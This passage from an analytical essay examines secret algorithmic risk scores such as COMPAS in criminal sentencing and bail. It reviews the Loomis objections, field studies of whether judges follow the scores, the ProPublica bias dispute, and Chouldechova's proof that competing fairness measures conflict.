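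Secrecy also makes it harder to prove that an improper factor affected a sentence. Wisconsin requires clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on such a factor, but a defendant who suspects that one entered through the score can't examine the formula to check.

A harder objection to answer is that judges are opaque too. Horne gave several reasons for ruling out probation, but he didn't say how much each counted, and nobody expects a judge to do that. If unknown weights make a score unfair, they would seem to make most sentences unfair. Simmons (2018), in *Big Data, Machine Judges, and the Legitimacy of the Criminal Justice System*, adds that judges work from the same arrest records as the software, so complaints about biased data apply to both. Software at least lets people measure the bias and adjust for it.

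A court that rejects risk scores goes back to human judgement, which is also prone to error. Simmons cites a review of 136 studies in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by ten per cent on average. After Lucas County in Ohio adopted a new risk tool for defendants awaiting trial, the share released without bail rose from 14 to nearly 28 per cent, and the share who committed crimes after release fell from 20 to 10 per cent. Other changes in the county could explain some of the improvement, and bail is a different decision from sentencing.

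Citron does not treat human judgement as safe. Stanford CIS's *Algorithms Are Great and All, But They Can Also Ruin Lives* quotes her as saying, about algorithms in general, that people are scared of human bias but "overconfident about what it is that computers can do".

A judge also differs from a formula. A defendant can argue with a judge before the decision, and a Wisconsin appeal court can overturn a sentence if the judge didn't explain his reasoning. A badly chosen weight affects every court that uses the software, not just one judge's courtroom. Most importantly, a judge couldn't write down his exact weights if he tried, whereas Northpointe has its weights as numbers and chooses to withhold them. Simmons, who favours predictive algorithms, wants judges to explain the algorithm's details to defendants, partly because people accept a decision more readily if the procedure seems fair.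 Judges can do this only if they know how the algorithm works.

Northpointe has a real reason to keep its formula secret, since a competitor could copy it. Freeman reports that the company's contract with Wisconsin was worth $1,765,334, and she thinks the court put business above justice. She points out that Florida had also defended secrecy in *Gardner*, arguing that people would speak more freely to investigators if their information stayed confidential. A plurality of the US Supreme Court considered reliability more important, although the defendant's life was at stake in that case. It's also unclear how much accuracy the secret formula adds. Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model using only four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) did as well as COMPAS.

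There are ways to check a formula without publishing it. Freeman suggests that Northpointe could show its code only to an impartial auditor, though she would prefer to open it to defendants and their experts. In 2008 Citron discussed a similar idea for the "No Fly" list, an independent board with security clearance that would count both the innocent people flagged and the terrorists missed. An auditor could check whether the weights were sensible, but the man with four wrong arrests would also need a right to have his score recalculated to learn whether he was still high risk. Together the two measures would meet much of Citron's objection and let Northpointe keep its trade secret, but a defendant who thought the weights were unfair would have to rely on the auditor's judgment.

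## What have research and law since 2016 shown about her objections?

Citron's case against the *Loomis* ruling rests partly on testable claims. In 2008 she argued that people who review a computer's result tend to accept it, and in 2016 that a defendant can do little to challenge a score if the defense doesn't know its weights. The best evidence on the first claim comes from courts that use tools other than COMPAS.

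### Do judges follow the scores?

In July 2002 Virginia began using a risk score statewide to sentence people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud. The state wanted to keep a quarter of its nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, which would free beds for violent offenders serving longer terms. A probation officer or prosecutor fills in a points checklist covering factors such as age, gender, employment and earlier convictions. If the total falls below a cutoff, a ticked box on the front of the judge's paperwork recommends an alternative punishment, such as probation, though the judge may ignore the recommendation.

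Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared Virginia offenders just below a risk-score cutoff with those just above it. Their scores were nearly the same but their recommendations differed, so a sudden difference in sentences at the cutoff should come from the recommendation. Offenders just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Virginia scores sex offenders with a separate tool, and a score above a cutoff raises the top of their recommended sentencing range. Sex offenders just above that cutoff got sentences 34 per cent longer than those just below it.

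The scores clearly changed sentences, but automation bias isn't the only possible reason. A Virginia judge who departs from the sentencing guidelines must explain why in writing, but probation counts as following them when the box is ticked. Some judges may have wanted to give probation anyway, and the box made it easier. Prosecutors also know the result during plea negotiations, and nearly nine in ten felony convictions in the state came from guilty pleas, so the score could affect a plea bargain before a judge saw it.

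Judges also often rejected the tool's advice. Fewer than half of the people it recommended for alternative punishment received it. Judges were especially unwilling to follow high scores for young defendants. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gives them more points, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. The tool's influence seemed to shrink over the years, whereas Citron had expected officials to become less able to question the computer.

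The expected benefits didn't appear. Longer sentences for people with high scores offset shorter ones for people with low scores, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This may be partly because crime is hard to predict. The best model Stevenson and Doleac could build explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in reoffending. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

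Yi-Jen Ho, a management scholar, viewed the same state's tool more favourably after examining over 50,000 convictions. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, the recommendations made low-risk offenders 16 per cent more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11 per cent for fraud and 6 per cent for larceny. About 14 per cent of people reoffended when the judge accepted a recommendation for an alternative punishment, compared with nearly 26 per cent when the judge incarcerated them despite it. Ho concludes that following the advice reduces crime. But judges may have incarcerated people who worried them for reasons the checklist doesn't cover, in which case the two groups differed from the start.

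Ho also found that judges rejected recommended alternatives more often for Black defendants, whose jail terms were on average a month longer than those of similar white defendants. In these cases the harm came from judges overriding the tool's recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac similarly found that judges were more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. They found no statewide change in racial disparities, but the gap widened in the courts where the tool had the most influence.

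*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) concludes that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignore their sentencing tool. It draws on interviews with 23 judges and other officials, who called the tool "useless", "boring" and "a waste of time". People don't always know what influences them, so interviews can't rule out a small effect.

A randomised trial avoids this problem. Researchers ran one in Dane County, Wisconsin, though it concerned bail rather than sentencing. At a first hearing, a court commissioner decides whether an arrested person can go free on a signature bond, which costs nothing, or must deposit cash. The county tried the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores people on their age and criminal history, and a formula that turns the scores into a recommendation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, commissioners saw the PSA in a randomly chosen half of the cases.

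Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases. Decisions differed from the recommendation 30.1 per cent of the time when the decision-maker hadn't seen it and 24.5 per cent when they had, so the advice shifted about one decision in eighteen. Most of the 75 per cent agreement would have happened anyway, though without the comparison group it might have looked like deference. The advice did not make decisions more accurate. Following the PSA automatically would have made them worse, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble.

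The effect was larger than average for people with high scores. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarise the full trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Among people who scored five out of six for the risk of a new crime, commissioners gave 58 per cent a signature bond without the PSA and 45 per cent with it. Yet new crimes were about equally common in the two halves of the trial, at 27 and 28 per cent of cases. Danser and colleagues suspect that the PSA sorted people poorly, and that bail changes the behaviour of only about one arrested person in twenty.

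Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this research in *Man and Machine* and conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges, with no sign of over-reliance. They think this should calm fears about automation bias. Their conclusion counts against the strong version of Citron's claim, in which a human reviewer adds almost nothing. But the main field studies did not test COMPAS, and a small average effect still matters to the person whose sentence changed. Overriding a score also does not always improve the decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 bail judges by Angelova and colleagues, in which some judges did better than the algorithm. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address does little to predict risk.

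### Do the court's warnings work?

The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on written warnings to stop judges from giving COMPAS too much weight. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested such warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, using fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended. According to Max Planck Law's summary of the study, the warnings changed participants' estimates of risk and their confidence, but didn't change their bail decisions or make them better at predicting who would reoffend. Using plainer language or telling participants how inaccurate the predictions were didn't help either.

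Only a stronger package of feedback, a reward for correct answers and striking graphical warnings clearly made participants follow the computer less, but they moved away from it more when it was closer to the truth. The participants weren't judges, and a sentencing judge who reads the same cautions every week may react differently. Still, the result counts against the court's main safeguard and weakens Citron's hope that training people to distrust computers would help.

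Green and Chen found a possible reason in their experiments with lay people. Participants couldn't judge how accurate a risk tool was, and they didn't rely on it more when it performed well. Being sceptical of scores in general doesn't help people tell a good score from a bad one. They might do better if they knew what had produced a score, as Citron's argument about secret weights implies, but these experiments didn't test that.

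### Testing COMPAS without the formula

Two months before the *Loomis* ruling, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida. It compared the scores given to more than 7,000 people in 2013 and 2014 with their later arrests. Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system* reports that 61 per cent of those COMPAS predicted would reoffend were arrested again within two years. For violent crime, the figure was only 20 per cent.

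Overall accuracy was almost the same for both races, at 62.5 per cent for white defendants and 62.3 per cent for Black defendants, according to a summary by Michigan's State Appellate Defender Office. But among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating, while among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have a low-risk one. ProPublica also found that, among defendants of the same gender with similar records, ages and later offending, Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score for general reoffending and 77 per cent more likely to get one for violence.

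Northpointe rejected the analysis and applied a different test of fairness, which COMPAS passed because people rated high risk reoffended equally often whatever their race. Some critics also objected that ProPublica had counted every score above four as high risk, including scores that Northpointe calls medium risk. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked this with the same data and found that the racial difference in mistakes remained when only scores above seven counted as high risk.

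*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified another error by ProPublica, a problem with date cutoffs that left too many reoffenders in the data. Correcting it lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent, so the 61 per cent success rate is probably too high as well. The correction barely changes the error rates behind the charge of racial bias.

### Why both sides could be right

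Chouldechova showed that ProPublica's and Northpointe's tests of fairness conflict whenever one group reoffends more than the other. The reason is an equation that holds for any tool that divides people into high and low risk:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people rated high risk among those who do not reoffend.
- p is the share of the whole group that reoffends.
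- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people rated low risk among those who do reoffend.

ProPublica compared false positive and false negative rates between the races, while Northpointe compared positive predictive value, the share of people flagged as high risk who reoffend. All three generally can't match when the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have a positive predictive value of 60 per cent and a false negative rate of 40 per cent, but 500 people reoffend in group A and 400 in group B. The score then correctly flags 300 people in group A and 240 in group B. It also wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people in group A who don't reoffend, or 40 per cent, and 160 of the 600 in group B, or about 27 per cent.

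| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Of these, rated high risk | 300 | 240 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| Of these, rated high risk | 200 | 160 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 0.40 | 160/600 ≈ 0.27 |

In both groups, 60 per cent of people rated high-risk reoffend, so the rating means the same in each. But a harmless person in group A is much more likely to be rated high-risk than one in group B. Suppose the tool flagged 40 per cent of the harmless people in group B, to match group A. That would be 240 people, as many as the reoffenders it flags there. A high-risk rating would then mean a 50 per cent chance of reoffending in group B and 60 per cent in group A.

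In Chouldechova's data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants were recorded as reoffending. The date error probably inflates both figures, but the conflict requires only that they differ. Arrests reflect policing as well as crime, so some of the difference may come from policing rather than behaviour.

How much this matters depends on how courts use the rating. If a high-risk rating always added twelve months to a sentence, harmless people in group A would serve an average of 4.8 extra months, and those in group B would serve 3.2. The gap shrinks if judges often ignore the score, as they did in Virginia, unless they ignore it more often for one race.

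Publishing the COMPAS formula would not remove this conflict. Researchers found it using only scores and arrest records, and the equation applies equally to a tool whose weights are all public. Someone still has to decide which errors matter most. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) calls the choice of what to predict, and of how to measure accuracy, "normative exercises". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say the same of choosing the cutoff for high risk, because a lower cutoff catches more reoffenders but also flags more people who would not reoffend. This supports Citron's older complaint that people who write software end up making policy. She proposed public comment as a remedy, and disclosing the formula makes that possible but can't replace it.

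### Reconstructing the formula, or doing without it

Outsiders have also learned something about the formula by imitating its scores. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) describes a model that estimates the COMPAS violence score from seven factors, including age, earlier arrests, race and gender. It explains 72 per cent of the variation in the scores. Its makers lacked some of the data that COMPAS uses, such as answers to questions about work and education. The result doesn't prove that COMPAS uses race, because race can stand in for other factors that the model lacks. The model is accurate enough to describe scores in general, but the man with four wrong arrests could not use it to find out whether his own rating should change.

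Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest it mostly adds up weighted factors. This fits the equation that Northpointe printed in 2012. Such a formula would be fairly easy to explain in court if the company released the weights.

Secret risk-score software may be easy to replace. Stevenson and Doleac cite research in which tools with only two inputs predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, which has access to 136. In another study they cite, age and the number of past missed court dates predicted future missed dates almost as well as machine learning with 64 inputs. These findings weaken the argument that courts must accept secrecy to get accurate predictions.

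Open tools are not especially accurate, though. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, which scored between 0.64 and 0.73. COMPAS scored 0.70 on the same measure for general reoffending in California, near the top of that range. The PSA still sorted people poorly in Dane County.

Judges' own forecasts may be no better. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) describes a study in which judges in Essex County, New Jersey, predicted the risk posed by 960 defendants in 1977 and 1978. Their predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with what the defendants did over the next twenty years, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Ludwig and Mullainathan think a bad algorithm is easier to repair than a judge's psychology, but they say current rules give the people who build or buy algorithms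 little reason to do it well. Citron demands tests before a state accepts any system for a similar reason.

### What courts and legislatures did

Risk scores remained common at sentencing after *Loomis*. Stevenson and Doleac counted 28 states that used them in 2019, and at least seven more where some counties did. Defendants had challenged the secret commercial tools, but courts had done little to restrict them. A later list in Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) includes an Alabama statute that defines risk assessment and sets guidelines for its use, and a Colorado statute that applies only to sex offenders.

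A state can use risk scores without a trade secret, as Virginia does. A public commission built its tools, and the judge gets the completed worksheets, so a defence lawyer can correct a wrong entry and recalculate the score. That answers the objection Citron made in *Loomis*. Outsiders can also see which factors the state has chosen and argue about them. In 2013 Virginia dropped employment and marital status from the nonviolent checklist, and Stevenson and Doleac found no resulting change in incarceration, sentence length, racial disparities or reoffending.

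COMPAS has not become similarly open. In 2026, ten years after the Wisconsin court made judges read a warning about the tool, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi still described Equivant's documentation of how it works as limited.

In 2021, Citron and Ryan Calo proposed that automation must strengthen the case for giving agencies power. This standard puts the burden on the agency before any defendant has to object. The sentencing and bail studies suggest that it could be hard to meet. Virginia and Dane County both used tools with known rules and left the final decision to judges, but neither saw a clear reduction in crime.
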